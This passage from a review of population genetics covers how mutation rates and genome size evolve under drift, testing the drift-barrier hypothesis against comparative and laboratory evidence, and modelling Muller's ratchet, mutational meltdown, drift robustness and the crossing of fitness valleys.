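Physical conditions can also matter by changing how many mutations arise between rounds of selection. Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, emphasise genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature. They reason that a lineage with too many harmful mutations per generation dies out, which sets an upper limit on the mutation rate. If human cells made as many errors per division as the bacterium *E. coli*, each child would have about 300 new mutations instead of about 100. On this view, large, long-lived animals need accurate DNA copying to survive, despite their small Ne. Baehr and Call accept that drift also sets a limit, so their theory is partly compatible with Lynch's.

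Accurate copying may take time and energy. If an antimutator reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction c, its net advantage in an asexual population is ηU − c, and selection stops lowering the mutation rate when ηU = c. With c = 0.0001 and Ne = 10 million, this happens at a mutation rate a thousand times the drift barrier. Population size would matter only in species where 1/Ne is larger than c.

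*The cellular, developmental and population-genetic determinants of mutation-rate evolution* (2008) argues that the lower bound on mutation rates can be explained without assuming that more accurate copying has a drawback, such as being slower. Lafond and colleagues find good evidence for such a drawback only in RNA viruses. In HIV, for example, faster versions of the copying enzyme are less accurate. Few experiments have looked for a drawback in organisms with DNA genomes, so its absence there is far from established.

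Some biologists have proposed that selection favours the mutation rate that gives the fastest long-term adaptation, since adaptation needs beneficial mutations. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* points out that a high mutation rate does harm in every generation, while its benefits come later.

A mutator can still spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation it caused. In a long-running *E. coli* experiment described by Lafond and colleagues, 3 of 12 populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher within 8,500 generations. They then adapted faster than the populations that kept the original rate. In one population, a mutator raised the rate 150-fold, and over about the next 10,000 generations two antimutators arose that each halved the rate.

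These bacteria were asexual. In a sexual population, recombination usually separates a mutator allele from the beneficial mutations it causes within a few generations, so the allele gains little from them. Lynch also objects that most models of an optimal rate predict higher mutation rates in larger populations, the opposite of what his hypothesis predicts.

In *Wanted*, Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that includes both predictions. They treat the mutation rate as one kind of biological noise, along with random variation in how organisms develop. Suppose a trait varies randomly around a mean z₀ with variance σ², and fitness falls with the square of the trait's distance from an optimum at zero. Noise changes average fitness by z₀² − (z₀² + σ²), or −σ², so it is harmful on average wherever the trait's mean lies. But if the mean is away from the optimum, some individuals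 land closer to it by chance, and if that change is heritable, a variant that increases noise can spread with it.

For a population at its optimum, all noise is harmful, and the theory reduces to the drift-barrier prediction that larger populations should evolve less noise. Away from the optimum, the prediction depends on population size. In populations of moderate size, selection acts mainly against noise, because harmful changes are much more common than beneficial ones. Above a critical size, beneficial changes are still rare but arise often enough for selection to favour more noise. Weinreich and colleagues have not yet calculated the critical size and plan to use simulations to find the optimal amount of noise.

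## Do mutation rates and genomes bear out the drift barrier?

Across all life, mutation rates fall as effective population size (Ne) rises, as the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts. The relation is weaker among animals, where generation time may explain it. Genome size shows no clear relation to Ne once biologists allow for shared ancestry. Mutation rates also seem to be well above the level at which drift alone would stop selection from lowering them.

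### Mutation rates from bacteria to humans

Biologists measure mutation rates by sequencing parents and their offspring, or by growing many lines from one founder and restarting each line from a single individual so often that selection removes few mutations. Measured rates range from about 10⁻¹¹ changes per DNA site per generation in some single-celled organisms to about 10⁻⁸ in humans.

*Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) added two informative species to the data, a bacterium with an exceptionally small genome and a single-celled alga with a large one. The rate per site fell both with Ne and with the amount of coding DNA. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, extended the test to insertions and deletions, which arise and are repaired in different ways from single-letter changes. They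 compared seven bacteria and eight eukaryotes, including these five species:

| Species | Coding DNA (million sites) | Ne (million) | Single-letter changes per site per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mesoplasma florum* (bacterium) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *E. coli* (bacterium) | 3.9 | 180 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Paramecium tetraurelia* (single-celled eukaryote) | 57 | 102 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Fruit fly | 23 | 0.9 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
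| Human | 37 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

*Paramecium* and *E. coli* have similar effective population sizes (Ne), but *Paramecium* has about 15 times as much coding DNA and a tenth of the mutation rate per site. Humans have roughly as much coding DNA as *Paramecium*, but their Ne is about 5,000 times smaller and their mutation rate per site is about 700 times higher.

The total rate of insertions and deletions in a species' coding DNA is the rate per site multiplied by the number of coding sites. On logarithmic scales, Ne accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in this total rate among the 15 species, and for 83 per cent after correction for shared ancestry. The correction matters because related species inherit similar traits. If all mammals have small populations and high mutation rates, and all bacteria have the reverse, comparing a hundred species of each may provide little more evidence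 than comparing one mammal with one bacterium.

Sung and colleagues found the relation between mutation rate and Ne even among single-celled species alone, where Ne accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Animals might have higher mutation rates simply because many cell divisions separate one generation from the next, but this cannot explain the relation among single-celled organisms, which divide once per generation.

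Mutation rates fall less steeply with Ne than the simplest theory implies. If each available antimutator cuts the rate by the same proportion, a tenfold increase in Ne should lower the genome-wide rate tenfold. The observed drop was about fivefold, or fourfold after correction for ancestry. Errors in the estimates of Ne would flatten the slope, but so would any force besides drift that keeps the rate up in large populations. The shortfall is clearest in multicellular species. *What Determines Levels of Mitochondrial Genetic Diversity in Birds?* notes that their mutation rates vary by about one order of magnitude while Ne varies by several.

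### Is the correlation built in?

Biologists estimate Ne by dividing neutral diversity by the mutation rate, so the mutation rate enters both sides of any comparison between the two. Suppose two haploid species each have a diversity of 0.02 and a true mutation rate of 10⁻⁹, which gives each an Ne of 10 million. If measurement error doubles the rate in one and halves it in the other, their estimated effective sizes become 5 million and 20 million. The species with the higher measured rate appears to have the smaller effective population, although the true values are the same in both.

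Sung and colleagues calculated that errors in the measured rates are far too small to produce the correlation they found. Using insertions and deletions also helps rule out this explanation, because the estimate of Ne uses only the rate of single-letter changes, and an error in one rate need not affect the other.

This deals with measurement error, but a second difficulty remains. Diversity varied about 200-fold among the 15 species and the single-letter mutation rate about 700-fold, so differences in estimated Ne came more from the mutation rate than from diversity. The two kinds of mutation rate also rise and fall together across species. If something other than drift lowered a species' mutation rate, and its diversity stayed in the usual narrow range, dividing diversity by the mutation rate would give a large Ne. Sung and colleagues reply that if the measurements are accurate, species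 with low mutation rates do have a larger Ne. That is true as long as diversity reflects long-term Ne, but it does not show that the larger Ne caused the lower rate.

A cleaner test compares mutation rate with diversity, because the two are measured independently. Sung and colleagues found that species with more diversity tended to have lower mutation rates, though the correlation was only marginal. The broad ordering of population sizes doesn't depend on dividing diversity by mutation rate, because microbes outnumber vertebrates by any count. Lafond and colleagues judge the correlation well supported across the tree of life, citing surveys by several groups, including one by Lynch and colleagues in 2023. They add that the same correlation would appear if greater accuracy had drawbacks for the organism, so it doesn't show that drift and mutation bias alone keep mutation rates from falling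 further.

### Bacteria evolving in the laboratory

Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, changed population size directly in *E. coli* grown for 1,000 days. Each day they moved a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of a culture to fresh medium and let it grow back, which gave effective sizes of about 2.5 billion, 7.5 million and 1,300. Some populations started from normal bacteria, and others from a strain that lacked mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, and that mutated about 70 times as fast. At the end, the team measured the mutation rates of two clones from each population.

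In normal bacteria, the rate of single-letter DNA changes rose 1.5-fold in the smallest populations and 1.3-fold in the intermediate ones, but did not change significantly in the largest. In the repair-deficient bacteria, the rate fell by 42 per cent in the smallest populations and 17 per cent in the intermediate ones.

The theory accounts for why the same small populations evolved in both directions. *E. coli* has about 3.9 million coding sites, so a 1.5-fold rise from the normal mutation rate adds about 0.0007 coding mutations per genome per generation. In an asexual population, harmful mutations in coding DNA could reduce a mutator's fitness by at most that amount. This is just below 1/Ne for the smallest populations, so the mutator would be effectively neutral in them. In the repair-deficient strain, a 42 per cent cut in the mutation rate prevents about 0.04 coding mutations per genome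 per generation, or fifty times 1/Ne. Selection could favour the cut even if only a tenth of those mutations were harmful.

The experiment is less informative about how the size of the change depends on Ne. In the repair-deficient strain, the smallest populations improved the most, although selection should have worked at least as well in the larger ones. This is probably because the smallest populations went through about 23,000 generations and the largest only about 3,300. Growing back from a ten-millionth takes about 23 doublings a day, compared with 3.3 from a tenth. The experiment also had only two populations for each combination of strain and daily dilution, and mutators could have spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations as well as by drift.

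Hitchhiking probably explains the largest change in the experiment. Wei and colleagues also kept some cultures on the same medium for 10 or 100 days before transferring a tenth of each. Normal bacteria on the 10-day schedule ended with an average mutation rate 121 times the original, and four populations had a detectable likely mutator within 59 to 99 generations. Bacteria on the 100-day schedule changed little, although their Ne was presumably lower. Wei and colleagues conclude that the drift barrier can't fully explain the difference, and suggest that mutators hitchhike most readily when conditions change at an intermediate pace. The 100-day populations also had far fewer generations to change, only about 33 counting just the regrowth after each transfer.

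### Yeast far above the estimated barrier

In 2021 Haoxuan Liu and Jianzhi Zhang published the most direct challenge to the hypothesis, *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. They let 96 lines of baker's yeast accumulate mutations for about 1,500 generations with almost no selection. They removed a repair gene to speed up the accumulation and restored it before measuring mutation rates. If the original strain had been at the barrier, nearly all large changes in the mutation rate should have been increases. Among the 44 lines in the main comparison, the rate was significantly higher in 19 and significantly lower in 13, and in 10 of those 13 it had fallen by at least half.

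Without selection on the mutation rate, its variance among seven natural strains should be about 40 million times the variance that new mutations add each generation. The observed variance was at least 540 times smaller than that. It was still at least 300 times smaller than expected when the calculation counted only the variance from mutations that lower the rate. Selection therefore seems to prevent decreases in the rate as well as increases, whereas under the drift-barrier hypothesis nothing selects against greater accuracy.

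Liu and Zhang also estimated where the barrier should lie in several species. The table gives both figures as mutations per functional genome per generation.

| Species | Ne | Estimated barrier | Observed rate | Observed rate divided by barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
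| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

The gap tends to be widest where Ne is large, as expected if accuracy has a drawback, which would matter more in large populations. The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about recombination and the harm done by each mutation, so the trend is more informative than their exact size.

One defence of the drift barrier is that improvements in copying may come in very small steps. Sung and colleagues calculate that, assuming free recombination and an average harm of 1 per cent per mutation, an antimutator must cut the rate of insertions and deletions by more than about 0.1 to 1 per cent in most species before selection can favour it. If nearly all available antimutators were weaker than that, the rate could stay far above the level at which even perfect copying would bring no benefit.

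The yeast results make this defence hard to sustain, because large reductions were easy to find. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, cut the mutation rate by 42 per cent. At yeast's observed rate, that prevents about 0.0007 mutations per generation. Even with free recombination, and again assuming each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the advantage would be about 140 times 1/Ne. Yeast mostly reproduces asexually, which would make the advantage larger. Selection should have removed the gene if its only effect were to cause mutations.

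Another defence, that mutators arise more often than antimutators and push the rate back up, cannot explain a gap of thousands. If B mutators arise for every antimutator, the rate settles where the next improvement has a selective advantage of ln(B)/(2Ne), which is only about 7/Ne even when B is a million. B would have to be about e²⁸⁰ to keep an improvement with an advantage of 140/Ne from taking over. The yeast lines suggest no such bias, although their 19 increases and 13 decreases do not measure B directly because each line carried hundreds of mutations. The formula also assumes that variants spread one at a time. If a population always carries many mutators, its average rate could be higher than the formula implies, but nobody has shown that this effect is large enough.

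The most plausible explanation is that many variants that lower the mutation rate have other effects. *PSP2* helps regulate autophagy, in which a cell breaks down and recycles its own parts, so the harm from losing it may outweigh the benefit of a lower mutation rate. Drift can still limit the spread of variants that have no such side effects, but the yeast evidence counts against the claim that drift alone sets the mutation rate.

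### Chromosome sets and sex

The hypothesis also makes predictions that do not depend on comparing Ne. Some yeasts can live with one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid), and they should copy their DNA more accurately in the state in which the species spends most of its time, because selection acts on errors in that state more often. Lafond and colleagues cite experiments that confirm this in two species. Baker's yeast is usually diploid and mutates less as a diploid, while fission yeast is usually haploid and mutates less as a haploid. However, Liu and Zhang found similar rates in the haploid and diploid forms of their baker's yeast. The experiments cited by Lafond and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines where selection on it is weak, but not that drift sets the rate in the more common state.

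Comparisons of sexual and asexual species support the drift barrier less well. At the same Ne, asexual species should evolve lower mutation rates, because an allele that raises the mutation rate stays linked to the harmful mutations it causes. Lafond and colleagues compiled studies comparing synonymous substitution rates, which roughly track mutation rates, between related lineages that reproduce differently. In all six comparisons with a significant difference, the asexual or self-fertilising lineage had the higher rate.

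Direct measurements are few and mixed. Asexual lines of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* mutate about twice as fast as lines that sometimes have sex, possibly because asexual reproduction lowers Ne. Among *Caenorhabditis* worms, an outcrossing species mutates about twice as fast as two self-fertilising relatives despite its larger Ne, possibly because self-fertilisation keeps mutators linked to the mutations they cause. The theory can explain either result after the fact, so these comparisons will test it only when researchers calculate in advance which effect should be larger.

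### Why animals differ so little

*Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* (2023) measured mutation rates by sequencing 151 sets of parents and offspring from 68 species of mammals, birds, fishes and reptiles. Rates per generation varied 40-fold and tended to be lower in species with a larger long-term Ne. But rates also rose with generation time, and long-lived species usually have small populations.

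According to Lafond and colleagues, Brooke Weinstein and Scott William Roy tried to separate the effects of generation time and Ne in 2026 by comparing models of which traits influence which. The data favoured a model in which generation time affects both Ne and the mutation rate, while Ne has no effect of its own on the rate. This is a serious but not decisive problem for the drift-barrier hypothesis in vertebrates. Biologists know generation times much more accurately than long-term Ne, and such an analysis can wrongly attribute the effect of a poorly measured trait to a well-measured one that is correlated with it.

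De Manuel and colleagues emphasise how similar mutation rates are across animals. In their compilation, almost all rates fell between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per site per generation, although generation times varied a thousandfold. Where rates came from comparing parents with offspring, they required at least five families per species. Small samples exaggerate differences between species, so the true range may be narrower still. However, researchers sometimes adjust their data filters until a rate looks reasonable, which would make species seem more alike than they are. De Manuel and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern, because substitution rates are also similar across species. They argue that such constancy points to strong selection, since drift alone would have let the rates diverge.

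Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, developed the extension of the hypothesis in which a mutator adds mutations every year. They split the rate per generation into two parts:

rate per generation = mutations before puberty + (years from puberty to reproduction × yearly rate in the cells that make eggs and sperm)

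Selection against a mutator that raises the yearly mutation rate depends on generation time multiplied by Ne, not on Ne alone. Among vertebrates, Ne is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of generation time. A species with generations a hundred times longer has about one-ninth the Ne, but the product is about eleven times larger. Selection for a low yearly rate should therefore be more effective in the long-lived species.

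Data from eight mammals are consistent with this. The yearly mutation rate after puberty was significantly lower in species with long generations, and nearly five times lower in humans than in mice. Human generations are 40 times as long as mouse generations, but the human rate per generation is only about 2.5 times as high. If humans had the mouse's yearly rate, their rate per generation would be nearly three times what it is. However, eight species is a small sample, and estimates for baboons and for aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, differed significantly depending on which research group's data were used. Zhu and colleagues add that faster metabolism or sperm production could also raise the yearly rate in short-lived animals.

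Their model explains the low yearly rates in long-lived animals better than it explains why rates per generation are similar. Selection against a mutator depends on how many extra mutations it adds per generation, whether or not they build up year by year. Other things being equal, the rate per generation at the barrier should therefore be proportional to 1/Ne. Species with generations a hundred times longer should then have a rate per generation about nine times higher. In vertebrate data compiled by Wang and Obbard in 2023, the rate is less than three times higher, so part of the similarity still needs another explanation.

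Selection against mutators, variants that raise the mutation rate, may be stronger because they also harm body cells. *Population Genetics of Mutation Rate Evolution*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, searched the genomes of about 200,000 British people for mutators in eight DNA-repair genes. The method could detect variants that raise the rate as little as 1.5-fold, and standard drift-barrier theory predicts that some should have become common enough to find. The search found none. The thesis argues that mutators also cause mutations in body cells, leading to cancer and other diseases, so selection against mutators is stronger than their inherited mutations alone would imply. If so, the usual calculation puts the human barrier too high, and the gap between the barrier and the observed rate is wider than Liu and Zhang estimated.

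### Genome size

If Lynch's reasoning about useless DNA is right, genomes should be larger where drift is stronger. Much of the difference in size comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome.

Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, tested whether drift explains differences in genome size across 807 species of mammals, birds, ray-finned fishes, insects and molluscs. They used dN/dS to measure the long-term strength of drift, because it should be higher where drift is stronger. They could estimate the amount of transposable elements in 672 of the species.

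The raw data seemed to support the prediction. Species with a higher dN/dS had larger genomes and somewhat more transposable elements, and dN/dS accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in genome size and 9 per cent of the variation in transposable elements. After correction for shared ancestry, there was no sign across animals that stronger drift led to more transposable elements, and within groups only a few weak associations remained, in fishes and birds. Mammals that are small, breed early and live at high densities should have a larger Ne and therefore fewer transposable elements, but they tended to have more.

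Measurement problems are unlikely to explain why Marino and colleagues found no link between stronger drift and larger genomes. They did find the expected strong link between transposable elements and genome size, so their data were good enough to reveal a large effect. Their measure of drift, dN/dS, is imperfect because beneficial substitutions also raise it, but Lewin and Eyre‐Walker used their estimates of Ne instead and also found no link between small Ne and large genomes after allowing for ancestry. Marino and colleagues suggest that each lineage's history matters more, including how active its transposable elements have been and how well its cells silence them.

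The contrast between the compact genomes of bacteria and the large genomes of animals and plants remains, and drift plausibly contributes to it because extra DNA uses energy. But the large genomes of big-celled organisms may come from only a few ancient changes, and these organisms differ from bacteria in many other ways. The comparison can't separate the effect of Ne from the effects of cell structure, and the groups with enough species for a proper test do not show the predicted trend.

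### Transcription errors in symbiotic bacteria

Some bacteria live only inside the cells of insects, which pass a small number of them to each offspring, so drift in these bacteria is strong. Zhu and colleagues note that some such symbionts have minimal repair systems and very high mutation rates, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts high error rates in transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. But in 2016 Charles Traverse and Howard Ochman found that transcription error rates in insect symbionts were no higher than in *E. coli*.

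Weak selection on these errors does not explain the result by itself. If selection in *E. coli* were strong enough to improve transcription, the symbionts should have lost some of that improvement. If it were too weak even in *E. coli*, *E. coli* and the symbionts should be similarly accurate, but population size would not explain the accuracy of either. Alternatively, the enzyme that makes RNA may be so essential that most changes that reduce its accuracy also damage its main function, so selection removes them even in a small population.

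## What becomes of traits that selection cannot act on?

A trait that selection cannot act on keeps changing, because mutations continue to alter it and some of these mutations spread by chance. Members of one population stay similar to each other, but separate populations diverge. In all of them, the trait tends to shift in whichever direction mutation changes it on average.

### Wandering and mutation bias

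Suppose the amount of pigment in a bacterium has no effect on fitness. Each generation, one cell in a thousand gains a mutation that lowers the amount by one unit 60 per cent of the time and raises it by one unit 40 per cent of the time. The expected average then falls by 0.001 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.0002 units per generation, whatever the population size. After 100,000 generations, it has fallen by 20 units.

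Mutation also adds about 0.001 to the variance each generation, while drift removes a fraction 1/Ne of the variance within a population, as it does with heterozygosity. The variance within a population therefore settles near 0.001 × Ne, which is 1 when Ne is 1,000. As in Buri's flies, the variance that drift removes reappears as variance between populations, which reaches nearly 100 after 100,000 generations. The square roots of these variances give the typical differences, so cells typically differ from their flask's average by about one unit, and the flasks' averages differ from the overall average by about ten.

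The downward trend slows as fewer sites remain that can still mutate downwards. Without selection, the steady-state formula for a site with two alleles reduces to the ratio of the two mutation rates. If mutations to the low-pigment allele are ten times as frequent as mutations back, about one site in eleven has the high-pigment allele in the long run, whatever the population started with.

A trait can also stop being neutral as it changes. A protein may lose a little stability without consequence, but once it is close to unfolding, a further loss of the same size can reduce fitness by more than 1/Ne, and selection then acts against it.

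### Mutation-accumulation experiments

Biologists measure mutation rates in lines that pass through only one or two individuals per generation. These lines also show how mutation affects fitness when selection is very weak. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, selection there can neither promote nor remove mutations that change fitness by less than about 25 per cent. Fitness usually declines slowly in these experiments, which is evidence that mutation is biased towards harm.

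In *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness Over 400 Generations*, Matsuba, Lewis and colleagues (2012) bred 100 lines of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* from a single worm per line in each generation, for 250 generations. Fitness fell by about 0.12 per cent of its original value per generation. The lines also diverged. The ancestor left about 149 offspring per worm, while five of the fittest lines left between 123 and 149, and five of the least fit left between 26 and 72. These ten lines came from the extremes, so typical lines differed less.

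In other species, the results range from no detectable decline to extinction. *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae* reports no sign of decline in most lines of three of four species after about 270 generations, possibly because these algae mutate very slowly. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports that all 20 lines of one single-celled species died out within 16 single-cell transfers, while a related species lost only two lines in the same time.

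The first replicated mutation-accumulation experiment in a mammal shows how hard it is to measure small declines in fitness. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues bred 55 lines of mice by brother-sister mating for 21 generations (*An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, 2024). Average litter size rose by 13.5 per cent, apparently because conditions improved. Compared with mice from embryos frozen near the start, however, litter size and the number of surviving offspring had fallen by about 0.2 per cent per generation. This suggested genetic damage, but the margin of error included zero.

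The size of each mutation's harmful effect matters as much as the average decline in fitness. Chebib and colleagues cite an experiment in which worms bred in groups of ten lost almost no fitness. They infer that most of the damage in single-worm lines comes from mutations with large effects, which selection can remove even in tiny populations. Mutations with very small effects could still accumulate in groups of ten, but too slowly to detect in a laboratory.

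### Muller's ratchet

In a population without recombination, harmful mutations can accumulate even when each one reduces fitness by much more than the 1/Ne threshold calculated from the number of individuals. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

In an asexual population, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations form the best class. Each generation, some of their offspring gain a new harmful mutation and leave the class, but the class persists because its remaining members reproduce faster than average. If the class is small, its members may by chance leave no offspring, or only offspring with new harmful mutations. No other individual can then produce offspring with so few mutations, unless a rare mutation reverses an earlier one. The class with the next fewest mutations becomes the best, a step known as a click of Muller's ratchet.

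The speed depends mainly on the size of the best class. Let U be the number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, and let each reduce fitness by s. In a large population, the best class loses a fraction U of its offspring to mutation. It makes up the loss when its fitness advantage over the average is also U, which happens when the average individual carries U/s more mutations than the best class. The numbers of mutations follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, so the size of the best class is about

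n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

With N = 10,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the best class has about 67 members. If s is 0.01, the formula gives less than one, and the ratchet clicks very often. Milder mutations accumulate more easily because they persist for longer.

No exact formula for the speed is known, but Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, give a rule of thumb. It uses the ratio

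γ = U / (s × ln(NU))

When γ is between 0.5 and 1, the average time between clicks is roughly proportional to n₀. When it is below 0.5, clicks become exponentially rare. In the example with s = 0.02, γ is 0.72, so the ratchet turns, but it would almost stop if the population were larger than about 220,000. In the population of 10,000, s is 200 times 1/N, so such mutations would have practically no chance of fixation under Kimura's formula with N in place of Ne.

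Recombination stops the ratchet because two parents with different mutations can have offspring with fewer than either. Even a little can be enough. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* modelled a mostly asexual plant population and found that a recombination rate of 6 per cent restored the class with the fewest mutations within one generation. Without recombination, estimates of the time between clicks in a population of 1,000 range from 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula.

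### Mutational meltdown

The ratchet leads to extinction only if falling fitness eventually reduces the number of individuals. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) models this for viruses treated with drugs that raise their mutation rate. In the model, each individual initially leaves w₀ offspring on average, the environment can support at most K individuals, and every mutation lowers reproduction by a fraction s. There is no recombination, and there are no beneficial mutations.

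Take w₀ = 2, K = 1,000, s = 0.005 and one new mutation per genome per generation. Their formulas then describe three phases:

1. Mutations accumulate until the last mutation-free individual disappears, after about 7 generations.
2. The ratchet clicks repeatedly, but the population stays at 1,000 because individuals still leave more than one offspring on average.
3. When the average individual carries about 138 mutations, it leaves only one offspring. Further mutations make the population shrink, and it dies out about 53 generations later.

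Population size does not fall during the second phase, because surplus offspring make up for the lost fitness, so a census would not reveal the coming extinction. Doubling K would delay extinction only slightly, since the extinction time grows with the logarithm of K. Extinction comes soonest when s is intermediate, because very mild mutations do little damage and selection removes severe ones efficiently.

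Sexual populations escape Muller's ratchet, but harmful mutations with effects near or below 1/Ne can still become fixed one by one. As the population shrinks, 1/Ne rises and more harmful mutations fix, which lowers fitness and shrinks the population further. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, calculated the critical size below which this feedback begins. With 100 harmful mutations for every beneficial one and an average benefit of 0.1 per cent, the critical size was about 3,700 diploid individuals. Linkage between mutations raised it to about 4,600.

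In a second feedback, called mutational drought, a smaller population produces fewer beneficial mutations to offset the harmful ones. When a population near the critical size in a stable environment lost a few individuals, the drop in gains from beneficial mutations was 85 per cent as large as the rise in losses from harmful ones. If the environment was changing, even slowly, the shortage of beneficial mutations usually became the larger problem.

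### Why decline can stop

Models of unlimited decline usually assume that a constant proportion of mutations is beneficial, or that none are. This assumption becomes less realistic as fitness falls. If a trait depends on 100 sites and all have the good allele, every mutation at those sites makes it worse, but once 30 have the bad allele, there are 30 ways to improve it. Compensatory mutations, which make up for damage elsewhere in the genome, also become more useful.

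Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011), in *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, argue that an asexual population of any size has a level of fitness at which gains and losses balance. Above that level, harmful mutations accumulate faster than beneficial ones can offset them, and below it, beneficial mutations more than make up for the harmful ones. Their formula gives the share of mutations that must be beneficial to keep fitness steady, which is about a quarter for 1,000 individuals with one mutation per genome per generation and a selection coefficient of 0.01. Larger populations need a smaller share, so they settle at a higher fitness.

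The balance between harmful and beneficial mutations may be harder to reach when individuals compete only with their neighbours, because a beneficial mutation then spreads slowly. *Rare beneficial mutations cannot halt Muller's ratchet in spatial populations* (2018) argues that rare beneficial mutations cannot stop harmful ones from accumulating in such populations.

The clearest test used φX174, a virus that infects bacteria. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, exposed the virus to a mutagen and repeatedly cut its populations to 3, 10, 30 or 100 viruses. After 90 transfers, all six populations of 3 or 10 that had started with high fitness had lost fitness. Of four that had started with low fitness, one gained fitness, two hardly changed and one declined slightly, so the two groups ended closer in fitness. Five of the six larger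 populations ended fitter than the high-fitness ancestor. Silander and colleagues then kept three copies of the fittest of these at 250 viruses for 55 more transfers, and its fitness no longer changed significantly.

The next experiment measured the effects of new mutations in lines whose fitness differed about 300-fold. The estimated share of beneficial mutations was zero in the fit lines and 16 per cent in the unfit ones, while the average effect size did not differ significantly. Simulations independently suggested that about 18 per cent of new mutations would have to be beneficial for fitness to hold steady in the smallest populations. This agreement strongly supports the balance, although only a few populations approached it from below.

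The worms studied by Matsuba and colleagues showed no such slowing. The five fittest and five least fit lines each founded new lines that accumulated mutations for another 150 generations, and fitness still declined by an average of about 0.12 per cent per generation. The less fit group declined slightly faster, but not significantly. This does not contradict the virus result, because selection among single worms is too weak to favour most beneficial mutations, and the worms' fitness had fallen much less. Worm populations can recover once selection resumes. In *Rapid fitness recovery in mutationally degraded lines of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Estes and Lynch moved damaged lines into large, competitive populations, and the lines regained fitness quickly.

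A population can recover its fitness without regaining its original traits. The virus populations reached similar fitness through largely different mutations, and the mutagen made exact reversals rare. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* found that, in a simulated population of 20,000, a few beneficial mutations with larger effects offset a great many slightly harmful ones. A population can therefore maintain its fitness while many individual traits remain worse than before.

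### Drift robustness

Small populations can also evolve genomes in which drift does less damage. LaBar and Adami (2017) showed this in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* using Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations, then tested every possible single mutation in the most common program from each population.

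Slightly harmful mutations, which reduced fitness by less than 5 per cent, made up 11 per cent of mutations in the programs from small populations and 31 per cent in those from large populations. LaBar and Adami then put each program into new populations of 50 for 1,000 generations. Programs from small populations typically lost 1 per cent of their fitness, and those from large populations lost 6 per cent.

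Small populations cannot keep improvements that consist of many small steps, because drift undoes them, but they can keep improvements whose loss would be severe, because selection still removes very harmful mutations. Over time, they end up with designs in which few possible mutations are slightly harmful. LaBar and Adami still found this difference between small and large populations when they compared programs of equal fitness, so it did not arise only because the small populations had adapted less.

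They also calculated when a population should settle on a robust design instead of a slightly better but fragile one. If the fragile design has a fitness advantage ε and takes n small steps to reach, the switch happens at a population size of

N = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the beneficial mutation rate divided by the average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, populations below about 230 favour the robust design if n = 2. If n = 10, the limit is about 2,070.

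This complicates the idea of a drift barrier at a fixed level of performance, because the fitness effects of the available mutations can evolve with population size. Calculating a small population's barrier from the mutations available to a large one could therefore overstate how far its performance will fall. Even with this robustness, the small populations still evolved about 10 per cent lower fitness than the large ones. When LaBar and Adami prevented harmful mutations, small populations matched the large ones' fitness, but the programs they evolved were fragile. The effect requires several alternative designs that populations can evolve between, and nobody has systematically tested how common it is in living organisms.

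### Crossing fitness valleys

Drift can occasionally help a population reach higher fitness. Suppose two mutations are beneficial together, but the first is harmful alone. A small population can fix the first mutation through drift and then gain the second. Biologists call this crossing a fitness valley, and it resembles the first step of Wright's shifting balance theory.

A large population almost never fixes the harmful mutation, but it always contains some carriers, and one of them may gain the second mutation. Suppose each mutation arises at a rate u per generation, the first reduces fitness by d, and the pair together increases it by s. In an asexual population, selection keeps the share of single mutants near u/d. They produce N × u²/d double mutants per generation, each with a chance of about 2s of taking over, so the crossing rate is about

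2Nu²s/d

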